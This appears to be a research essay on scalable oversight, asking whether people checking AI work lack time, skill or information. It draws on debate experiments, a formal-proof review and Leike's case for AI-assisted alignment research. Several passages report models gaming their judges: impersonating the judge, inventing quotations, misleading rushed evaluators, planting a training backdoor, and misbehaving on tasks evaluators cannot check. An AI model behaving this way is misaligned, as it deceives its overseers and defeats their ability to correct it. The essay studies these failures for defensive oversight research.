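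OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory shows how much expertise checking can take. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the theorem says that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that the written proof is 1,147 pages long. OpenAI submitted its work to a committee of five experts, including Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the prize problem that includes the theorem.

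Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for the committee was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At the start of November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and found that the formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed.

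The computer check therefore replaced the skill needed to follow the proof, but not the skill needed to recognise the theorem. It mainly saved the committee time, because its members could concentrate on the definitions. Outsiders can rerun the check, but they must either know enough physics to judge the committee's tests or trust the people who wrote them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a problem that a proof checker isn't designed to detect.

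### The elliptic-curve seeds

Computation can also replace private information, if the information has few possible values. Many digital signatures use a few standard elliptic curves that the US government published in 2000. A formula derives each curve from a *seed*, a string of 20 bytes. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people feared that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

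In October 2026 Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock. The answer had seemed lost when Jerry Solinas of the NSA died in 2023. According to the best-known story, which turned out to be wrong, he had made the seeds by hashing a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and had later forgotten the wording.

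Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, gives the details that a checker needs. For P-256, one of the standard curves, the check is as follows:

1. Start drand48 with the number 871696354, which is how a computer clock represents 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
2. Draw random bytes and divide them into strings of 20.
3. Compare the 1,842nd string with the published seed, which begins C49D3608.

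This takes no knowledge of elliptic curves and only 36,840 bytes of output, which a laptop produces in an instant. Finding the start time takes much more work, even for someone who has already guessed the method. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and the furthest seed in Valsorda's list is the 7,026th string after its start time. Trying that many strings for every second takes about 440 billion comparisons. There are 2^160 possible seeds, so the chance that a random one would be among those strings is less than one in 10^36, which is too small for a match to be a coincidence.

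To see why the generator stopped where it did, a checker also has to test whether each string gives a valid curve. Valsorda did this by rewriting the whole procedure in another programming language. Such calculations were state of the art in 1997 and now take ordinary software a few minutes. They showed that the procedure yields 21 valid seeds. The NSA published ten of them, and nobody has explained why it skipped the other 11.

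Even so, the result leaves little room for a hidden weakness. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to rig a curve that would need 2^70 seeds to choose from. Valsorda points out that if the NSA had been free to pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about 2^30 choices, about a trillionth as many.

The search succeeded because the generator started from a clock. If the NSA had rolled dice for every byte, computation could not have shown where the seeds came from, and a witness's memory would have been the only evidence.

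### Seeing everything and understanding little

Some cases are hard to assign to any one gap. Arbital gives an example based on a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The hash function SHA-256 is one. Suppose an overseer wants a string y that is the hash of "111" followed by some 128-bit string x. The agent picks x at random, computes one hash and hands over y. The overseer sees only y and has to decide whether such an x exists.

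The overseer seems to lack information. The agent knows x, and if it reveals x, the overseer can check the work by computing a single hash. Being smarter than the agent doesn't help, because x was chosen at random.

But x follows from what the overseer can already see, as a signer's secret key does and the dinner guest's identity does not. With enough computation, the overseer could find x by trying every possible value. If x had only 40 bits, this would take the laptop from the first example about 30 hours. With 128 bits, it would take around ten trillion years even at a billion billion tries a second. On this view the overseer lacks computation, and the two cases differ only in how much is needed.

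Skill could also be the answer, because nobody has proved that SHA-256 is hard to reverse, and a skilled enough mathematician might find a quick method. But nobody is known to have that skill, so this is the least useful of the three answers.

These answers don't really conflict, because several combinations of resources would let the overseer succeed and each answer describes one of them. In practice, the overseer needs to know which missing resource someone can supply, and here that is x.

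In Arbital's companion example, even that fails. The overseer now wants a string that is *not* the hash of "111" followed by any short x. An honest agent picks its string at random, so it has no x to reveal, and an agent that cheats will keep its x secret. One remedy is to make the agent produce its string in a provably random way. For instance, the agent could commit to a string, and the overseer could then pick another at random and combine the two bit by bit. The result is random even if the agent cheated. Similarly, the timestamps are reassuring about the elliptic curves because they show that the NSA had little choice over the result. But Arbital doubts that this remedy extends to very different problems. A random string wouldn't work as a plan to defend a computer network, for example.

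An overseer who has all the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can compute what the model would do with any input. In the strictest sense, then, the overseer is missing no information. But like the overseer in Christiano's network example, they may still not know why the model treats some traffic as dangerous.

If we treat this as a lack of computation, the obvious remedy is to learn from the same training data with a bigger computer. But that might only produce a second model whose weights the overseer can't read either. If we treat it as a lack of information, the overseer could ask the model for its reasons. This could work if the reason is that the same pattern preceded three earlier break-ins, because the overseer can look those up. It works less well if the model relies on a faint regularity across millions of examples that nobody can put into words.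 The overseer could ask to see the model's internal reasoning instead, but as Arbital points out, using it requires some understanding of how the model thinks.

That makes skill the most plausible answer for many cases. A straight line fitted to data has two weights, and anyone who can read a graph understands what they mean. With a large model, two people can study the same weights for the same time and one can learn much more than the other. But it may take more than a lifetime to acquire enough of this skill, and then it is hard to say whether the overseer lacks skill or time.

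Overseers can sometimes find out by experiment whether they lack time, skill or knowledge. They can plant a fault in the model, then give the same reader ten times as long, bring in a more experienced reader, or provide access to the training data, and see which change exposes the fault. If they hadn't planted a fault and none of the three changes exposed one, they wouldn't know whether they still lacked something or there was nothing to find.

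## Experiments on judges who lack information and judges who lack skill

Experiments on debate have rarely varied a judge's time, skill and information separately. Researchers run them to learn how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they have to make the judge weaker than the debaters. The best-known experiments do this by letting only the debaters read a text. Others use a less able AI model as the judge, or people who don't know the subject. In related work, researchers have limited human evaluators to a few minutes.

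Researchers study a knowledge gap by hiding a text from the judge, a skill gap by using a less able judge, and a cost gap by limiting the judge's time. But the judge in a debate also gets help, so these experiments measure whether arguments from other people or models can make up for what the judge lacks. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In most versions, the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would do no better than chance.

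### Stories that the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, which the judges hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, although the debates were about a third shorter.

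The same 19 people served as debaters and judges, so the people in the two roles had about equal ability. Before hearing any arguments, the judges nearly always put the odds close to even, which is good evidence that they didn't know the story.

The stories were out of copyright, so they were private only by the rules of the experiment. Judges also had a reason to hurry. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability of p, after asking for t extra rounds, scored

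log₂ p − 0.05t.

Before the penalty, a judge scores −0.32 for assigning the correct answer a probability of 80 percent and −0.15 for assigning it 90 percent. This improvement outweighs the penalty for three extra rounds but not for four. Michael and colleagues included the penalty because debaters with unlimited rounds could quote the entire story, and the judge would know everything the debaters knew. The result therefore depends on limited time as well as hidden information.

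In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models and used both people and models as judges. The questions again had two possible answers.

| What the judge gets | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | 89% (readers in an earlier study) | 92.5% |

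Debate closed a little over 60 percent of the gap in accuracy between AI judges guessing and AI judges reading the story. People seem to have done nearly as well with a debate as with the story, but the 89 percent accuracy for reading the story comes from different readers, and Khan and colleagues expected that figure to be too low for the questions they had selected.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by having each one write up to 16 versions of an argument and use the most convincing. This made judges of debates more accurate, whereas judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. This is probably because a debater's opponent has read the same story and can point out a misused quotation, while a consultant faces only the judge. In the human experiment, Michael and colleagues attributed 52 percent of the mistakes in consultancies to consultants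 obscuring the relevant evidence.

None of this requires the debaters to be more skilled than the judges. Khan and colleagues describe their judges as lacking the text but "otherwise as capable" as the debaters, and acknowledge that future models may be stronger than their supervisors in other ways too.

### Handing over the article

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared judges who lacked information with judges who lacked skill. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In five, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth used questions with images, which both the judge and the debaters could see.

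Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued every side, and four models each served as the judge. The table compares the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when they answered without help or an article.

| Judge | Article hidden | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better, but only just statistically significant |
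| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges here because they were weaker than the debaters but could still make some use of the arguments. When nothing was hidden from them, debate helped them slightly at most, so most of the benefit in the hidden-story experiments probably came from the debaters passing on facts.

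On the three tasks with articles, every judge did better with the article than with a debate about it, including Gemma 7B, which had gained nothing from the debates. A debate is therefore a poor substitute for a document that an overseer can obtain and read. Debaters choose which passages to quote, and a judge who sees only those passages may miss the one that matters.

Some documents are too long to read. At 250 words a minute, a story from Michael and colleagues' experiments takes about 20 minutes to read, and a typical debate takes about four. A judge who can read the story may still prefer the debate to save time. Researchers would have to test whether that is wise by comparing judges who spend four minutes reading a debate with judges who spend four minutes searching the story.

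Giving a judge an article can make up for a lack of skill as well as a lack of information. One of the three tasks used GPQA's specialist science questions, with articles that explained the answers. A judge with such an article needs to know less science, just as Krumdick and colleagues' judges needed to know less finance when they had an expert's answer. But an AI system like Christiano's network defender may have no such article to give a judge.

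Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose a side, which is closer to how people use AI. On the tasks with articles, the consultant chose correctly 88 percent of the time. Consultants who chose wrongly convinced judges about as easily as those who chose correctly. Debate made judges much better at noticing wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones, and consultancy was more accurate overall on these tasks. Debate may still be preferable for training, where catching wrong answers matters most.

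### When the critic can see more than the judge

Debate has had mixed results when nothing is hidden from the judge, which raises the question of which judges it can help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution. A second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

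The gains in the table are in macro-F1, the average of a score for identifying correct solutions and a score for identifying wrong ones. A judge who approves everything therefore scores badly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the proposer solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7 or 14 points, depending on the instructions |
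| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 16 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | None detectable |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | None detectable |

The difference in solving ability between the proposer and the judge doesn't explain where debate helped. Debate helped in the first row, where the proposer was less than nine points ahead, but not in the last row, where the proposer was 13 points ahead.

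Elasky and colleagues also measured how much better each model was at checking solutions than at finding them, which they call the *generator–verifier gap*. Models that solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems correctly labeled 76 to 91 percent of the solutions. The gap did not predict the debate results. Every pair had one, including the two that gained nothing, so debate needs more than verification being easier than generation.

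Guessing could account for much of that difference. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the problems, so it can check solutions to those problems by comparing them with its own. If it guesses "right" or "wrong" on the remaining 40 percent, it will label 80 percent of all the solutions correctly. A model that solves 74 percent would label 87 percent correctly in the same way.

The *critic–judge gap* did predict the results. This gap is how much better the critic is than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, when the judge sees only the problem and the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairs that gained from debate, and about equal to the judge in the other two. This makes sense, because a critic that misses the same errors as the judge can't point them out, even if checking is much easier than solving for both.

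The judge also has to test what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues checked transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict for signs that it had worked through the problem itself. In debates, the three judges that benefited from debate did this at least 90 percent of the time. gpt-oss-20B did it 82 percent of the time in consultancy but 31 percent in debate, where it often summarized the disagreement instead of finding out who was right.

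With only five pairs, a quantity unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a careful judge would benefit from a critic no better than itself, or whether a careless judge would benefit from a much better one.

Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no detectable difference, so this kind of oversight could take less work without them. A second consultant didn't help in the same way on the programming problems, which suggests that the benefit came from an independent check rather than from extra computation.

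On harder questions, a weak judge may be unable to use the arguments at all. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had weaker models judge expert-level questions on which two stronger models disagreed. With standard debate, judges were right 49.2 percent of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. When the stronger models could instead look for the source of their disagreement and revise their answers, accuracy rose to 62.1 percent.

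This is encouraging for anyone who wants better answers, but it is weaker evidence about checking. When the two advisers agree, the judge will usually accept their answer, so accuracy depends mostly on which adviser persuades the other. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth. If both were trying to mislead the judge, their agreement would not protect the judge from a wrong answer.

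### Did the human judges lack skill or facts?

Elasky and Jiang used only models as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also used people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants had started with a false general belief about the topic.

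Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate group that questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group's lower starting point makes the contrast look larger than it is, because answering by coin toss would have raised that group's accuracy to 50 percent. After the treatments, the groups were about nine points apart.

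Carro and colleagues call the participants non-experts, and nobody hid a text from them, but it isn't clear that they lacked skill. One question was whether an accident in 2000 that disrupted the market for supersonic aircraft involved a commercial flight or a test flight. An aerospace engineer who had never heard of the accident couldn't work that out. For questions like this, participants lacked public facts that they could have quickly found with a search engine. Other topics, such as the safety of "mirror life" made from mirror-image molecules, may demand more expertise.

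The result is still useful, because people often ask AI systems about things they could look up but haven't. It shows that debate can help people choose between claims about unfamiliar subjects, but it is much weaker evidence that debate lets people judge reasoning they can't follow. For comparison, it would be useful to give another group a short encyclopedia article on each topic, as Kenton and colleagues gave their judges the article.

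A consultant's failure to help is consistent with other evidence on persuasion by a single AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their initial answer. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident in the correct answer. But 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

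In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most of the larger AI judges already had the facts, so debate could add little. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a change that wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs, accuracy started near 50 percent and debate helped some models but not others. This tests whether a model will abandon a belief it has been told to hold, not whether it has the skill to judge.

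The results for the small models come closer to testing skill. Gemma-3-4B scored 72 percent before the debates and 48 percent after them. Like Gemma 7B in the earlier experiment, a judge that is too weak may do better without hearing the arguments.

### Training against a weakened judge

In all these experiments, the debaters followed instructions but didn't learn from the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a judge's verdicts to train a model on mathematics problems. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the rewards, and reward hacking means getting those rewards without doing the task well.

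The model wrote a solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, another copy of the model wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge decided. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Both learned from these rewards, while the judge stayed the same. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

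Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or add comments about its own success, and did so in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's approval rose while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy held up for much longer and peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

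The judge was not much weaker than the solver. Alone, it could solve about 66 percent of the problems, slightly more than the solver could at the start of training. To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the same model's written reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. This is closer to reducing the judge's computation than to reducing its skill.

The weakened judge was easier to fool. But when the solver could rebut the critique before the verdict, training with the weakened judge reached almost the same accuracy as training with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals made no difference with the ordinary judge. They also added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, though the models there weren't learning. Extra argument may help mainly when the judge has too little opportunity to think.

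However, critics facing the weakened judge often made up quotations and attributed them to the solution. In early trials without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

They also trained critics on the correct answers in two ways. Critics trained to label solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but those rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct label improved only slowly. Even a large gap between critic and judge may therefore be of limited use if the judge can't tell a sound criticism from a bluff.

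### A few minutes per answer

The best-known experiment on people with limited time came earlier, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. RLHF trains a model with rewards that imitate people's verdicts. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They could see the passage, run the program and write their own tests.

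Training made the models more convincing but hardly more accurate. On one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent after. For wrong programs, the share rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas those from the original model typically failed the first test.

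At 250 words a minute, an evaluator could read only about a fifth of a typical passage in the time allowed. Lack of time is therefore a plausible reason evaluators missed errors, but they all had the same limit before and after the model's training. So the experiment measures the effect of the training, but it doesn't show how many more errors evaluators would have caught if given an hour.

The experiment also involved missing information. On that version of the reading task, the reward was trained to imitate verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected from judges who couldn't read the story. The model was therefore trained to persuade people who knew only what it told them, but its answers were then judged by people who had the passage and too little time to read it.

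The result is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original training setup that made reward hacking much more likely. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

Other evaluations also set a single time limit. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which compares AI systems' work on freelance projects with a professional's, asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes deciding whether a project was acceptable. It predicts that evaluators will need longer as the work gets better, but it didn't test different limits.

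The question sets show that time matters, but not how much. Michael and colleagues used questions that most readers had got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story, but that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Because the questions were chosen for this difference, its size is weak evidence of how much time matters in other work.

Patent offices provide better evidence. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on examiners whose promotions gave them less time for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners have presumably gained experience, so a loss of skill is an unlikely explanation. But promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor reviews their work.

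### Varying time, skill and information separately

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment came closest to separating skill from information. On the three tasks with articles, each of four models answered with and without the article, so the judge's skill and information varied independently. The judges were all models, and the experiment didn't vary their time. None of the experiments with human judges varied time, skill and information independently.

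In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) treat the difficulty of each check and the human checker's effort, expertise and fatigue as separate quantities. They calculate when a series of small checks will be more reliable than one large check with the same total effort, even though mistakes can accumulate. Their simulations used only models, so researchers would still have to measure these quantities in people.

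An experiment could use a fixed set of debates and randomly assign judges five or 50 minutes, with or without the source document. Half of the judges would be specialists and half would not, which makes eight groups. About 710 judgments would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in accuracy from 60 to 70 percent due to any one of these three factors. That would take about 325 hours of judging, compared with the thousand or more that Khan and colleagues used. Testing whether extra time helps specialists more than non-specialists would take about four times as many judgments to detect a difference of the same size.

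## The argument that people can evaluate AI research they could not produce

None of the debate experiments asked judges to assess research, although some ambitious plans for AI safety depend on people doing exactly that. In December 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended one such plan in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. AI systems would do most of the work of alignment research, and people would evaluate it. The argument has three steps:

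1. In many domains, evaluating work is easier than producing it.
2. Alignment research is probably one of those domains.
3. People can therefore speed up alignment research by leaving the production to AI and spending their own time on evaluation.

Leike grants that the examples for step 1 don't prove step 2, but thinks they strongly suggest it. Step 3 also requires people's evaluations to be reliable, because developers would use the research to build the next generation of AI. As a safeguard, Leike proposes mistrusting whatever the AI produces and discarding anything that people can't rigorously evaluate. The AI would only have to help people make alignment progress faster than they could alone, so it wouldn't have to be safe in every setting or much smarter than its evaluators.

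### From spectators to backdoors

Leike offers examples from many parts of life, along with some exceptions. They involve different resources.

| Example | Checking compared with doing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NP problems | Easier | Takes less computation |
| Watching a sport or game | Easier | Takes less skill |
| Choosing a smartphone | Easier | Takes less skill, time and money than building one |
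| Appraising an employee | Easier | Takes less time, though the employee knows more about the work |
| Reviewing a conference paper | Easier | Takes less time |
| Buying a food supplement | Hard for the buyer | The buyer doesn't know what is in it and has no laboratory |
| Recognising a handwritten signature | Harder | The verifier lacks the signer's habits and may lack samples |
| Recognising a hashed picture of a dog | Far harder | The verifier doesn't have the picture |
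| Finding a backdoor planted through training randomness | Harder | The reviewer doesn't know that somebody chose the "random" numbers |

People can judge research they couldn't have produced only if judging it takes less skill than producing it, and among the examples only the games and the smartphone clearly show that gap. Leike argues that any sport worth watching must be easy enough for most of the audience to follow and hard enough to play that the best players stand out. He is probably right, but this means that games became popular partly because spectators could judge them, and nobody chose alignment research for that reason. Spectators can also rely on the players trying to win. If a match is fixed, they can still read the score, but they can't tell from it that the goalkeeper took a bribe.

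Consumer products also vary in how easily buyers can judge them. Buyers can compare two phones by using them and reading reviews. Leike notes that where buyers can't judge quality and regulation is weak, as with supplements, bad products often flood the market. Alignment research could resemble either market. A paper about a method that makes a chatbot more polite is a bit like a phone, since readers can try the method. A paper arguing that a future system won't deceive anyone is more like a supplement, since readers can't easily check whether the claim is true.

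According to the argument from employee appraisal, a company whose appraisals were no better than chance would lose out to competitors that did none. This supports a cost gap between checking work and doing it, but appraisals can be worthwhile without being very accurate. If appraising someone takes 20 hours a year and raises their output by 2 percent, the company gains the equivalent of 40 hours over a 2,000-hour year, even if the manager misses most of what the employee does.

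In Leike's backdoor example, an AI system writes code for training another model and secretly controls the random numbers that the code uses. This can give the trained model a hidden flaw even though the code looks normal. The trick is public knowledge, so a better-read colleague could explain it to a reviewer who has never heard of it. The reviewer would still have to find out where the numbers came from, and that information may be available only to the AI system. But the reviewer could avoid needing it by replacing the numbers with fresh random ones.

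### Who holds the secret?

In a talk for the research organisation FAR AI, Leike offered two exceptions from cryptography to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. Encrypting something is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. A listener replied that digital signatures are easier to check than to produce.

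When Leike and the listener compared the verifier with the generator, Leike took the generator to be the rightful signer, who has signed the same way for years, while the listener took it to be a forger who lacks the secret key.

| | Generator has the secret | Generator lacks the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten signature | Signing is easier than checking | Forging may be harder than checking against a sample |
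| Digital signature | Signing and checking are both easy | Forging is infeasible, while checking is easy |

Similarly, anyone with the key to an encrypted message can decrypt it about as easily as the sender encrypted it, so decryption is hard only for someone without the key.

An AI system that does research usually resembles the rightful signer of a message, because it knows what it did and the reviewer may not. A verifier can check a digital signature without the secret key only because cryptographers designed a public key for that purpose. Nobody has designed an equivalent for checking whether an AI system reported all of its failed experiments. Leike responds to such cases by arguing that exceptions matter only if they include the work we care about, and that academic research, including alignment research, is not an exception.

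### Twelve hours to review a thousand hours of work

Leike's main evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2021 its organisers sent a random tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees without telling either committee. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet the two committees made the same decision to accept or reject on 77 percent of the papers.

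Reviewers at such conferences are mostly researchers who write similar papers. The example is therefore evidence of a cost gap, which Leike estimates at more than 80 to one. It provides almost no evidence about whether a reviewer can judge work by someone much more able. Reviewers also generally have to trust that the authors ran the experiments they describe.

The 77 percent also looks better than it is, because both committees rejected most papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, report that the committees accepted 206 and 195 of the 882 papers, or 22.7 percent on average. Two committees that accepted this share at random would agree with probability

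0.227² + 0.773² = 0.649.

So chance alone would produce 65 percent agreement. The real committees got about a third of the way from there to perfect agreement.

Leike gives a second figure, 94 percent agreement on papers chosen for talks and "spotlights", the conference's highest honours. This figure seems to count every paper that neither committee honoured as an agreement. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, with three in common, so they disagreed on 48 papers and agreed on the other 834, or 94.6 percent. If both had chosen at random, they would still have agreed on about 94.1 percent of the papers. Each committee rejected outright more than half of the papers the other recommended as spotlights.

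Leike also compares these rates favourably with the 70 to 80 percent agreement among people who rated AI answers for OpenAI. But the comparison should also account for how often those raters would agree by chance. If they chose between two answers that were equally likely to win, chance agreement would be 50 percent. Agreement of 75 percent would then be halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which is better than the NeurIPS committees achieved.

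The two committees still agreed more often than chance would predict. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49 percent chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 15 percent for a paper that the first had rejected. Many disagreements were also harmless. In a follow-up survey of the people who had overseen the reviews, 48 percent of responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. But sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close prior work that the other had missed. These cases matter more for AI oversight because a developer may act on a flawed result.

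Agreement between two committees doesn't show that they were right, because both could prefer clear writing or a fashionable topic. If each had a 60 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 16 percent of the time and agree that the paper was fine. If they tended to overlook the same things, both would miss it more often.

Reviewing was also noisy at the much smaller 2014 conference, where the committees disagreed about 25.9 percent of papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026), which studies reviewing at another conference, ICLR, reproduces the 2021 rate in a simulation. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the choice more arbitrary. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to have AI systems write thousands of papers and then pick out the best few.

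### Why equal skill might be enough

The reviewing example is more useful to Leike's argument than these figures suggest, because the argument doesn't have to start with a skill gap. Leike claims that if evaluation is easier than generation, people with AI assistance have an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators". If the AI is about as good at research as its evaluators, a cost gap could be enough to give them that advantage.

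As with the seven-hour professional tasks, delegating could save time even if most of the results were bad. Suppose a good paper takes researchers 1,000 hours to write, and they spend 120 hours evaluating each AI paper, ten times as long as a NeurIPS committee. If they evaluate every paper correctly, delegating saves time as long as more than 12 percent of the AI's papers are good. A large gap between writing time and evaluation time would therefore still be useful if more careful checking shrank it tenfold.

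AI assistants that point out flaws might help people evaluate work they lack the skill to evaluate alone. Leike describes a series of levels, and level one contains tasks that people can evaluate reliably on their own. Developers train an assistant on those tasks, and people use it to evaluate harder work at level two. For example, a person who couldn't write a large program, or find its bugs, may be able to confirm a bug that the assistant points out. Level two would include all alignment research whose flaws people could recognise once somebody pointed them out. Assistants trained at level two could help with level three, and so on.

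Some early evidence for this came from an OpenAI experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find about 50 percent more flaws in summaries. The task wasn't hard for people, and Leike suggested that they may not have been very careful. If so, the critiques mostly made up for a lack of attention, and a harder task would better test whether they can make up for a lack of skill.

OpenAI also tried to measure whether a model's critiques left out flaws that it could detect. Researchers put deliberate flaws into some answers and trained the model to tell these from the originals. They then asked the model to write critiques and counted how often it mentioned the flaw. If the model could recognise 80 percent of the flaws but mentioned only 60 percent, the difference would be what Leike calls the *discriminator–critique gap*. The measured gap was surprisingly small, which was encouraging,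 but it didn't shrink in larger models. The method also can't detect flaws that the model doesn't recognise even after training.

Leike's last reply is that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people would be in trouble without AI too. Someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so every AI developer would have to find the solution independently, a situation Leike called "rough and also weird" in the talk. Researchers do learn from each other's papers, so they must be able to evaluate at least some ideas more easily than they could have produced them.

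### When the AI is more able or knows more

Even when checkers are as skilled as the people or AI doing the work, and checking takes less time than doing, there can be too much to check. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike hoped to automate 99 or even 99.9 percent of research tasks, which could multiply a team's output by 100 or 1,000. If each paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, reviewing 100 times the old output would take 1.2 times the team's working hours, and reviewing 1,000 times the output would take 12 times those hours. People would have to check a sample or rely on AI for most of the checking.

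AI systems may also not stay "similarly smart" to their evaluators for long. Leike told Filan that they would be vastly better than people at some research tasks and worse at others. A system that is no better than its evaluators overall might still use mathematics that none of them can follow. They could spend ten times as long on the paper without understanding the crucial step.

Critics help with this only if people understand the criticism. OpenAI ran preliminary experiments in which non-coders used AI assistance to look for problems in code, and according to Leike, they "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". So this kind of help requires a minimum level of skill. In the same interview, Leike stressed that evaluating alignment research isn't necessarily easy just because it is easier than doing it. Leike also acknowledges a related weakness in the levels, which is that it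 is hard to know which level a task belongs to, and an AI system might learn to recognise tasks that its evaluators can't check and misbehave on those.

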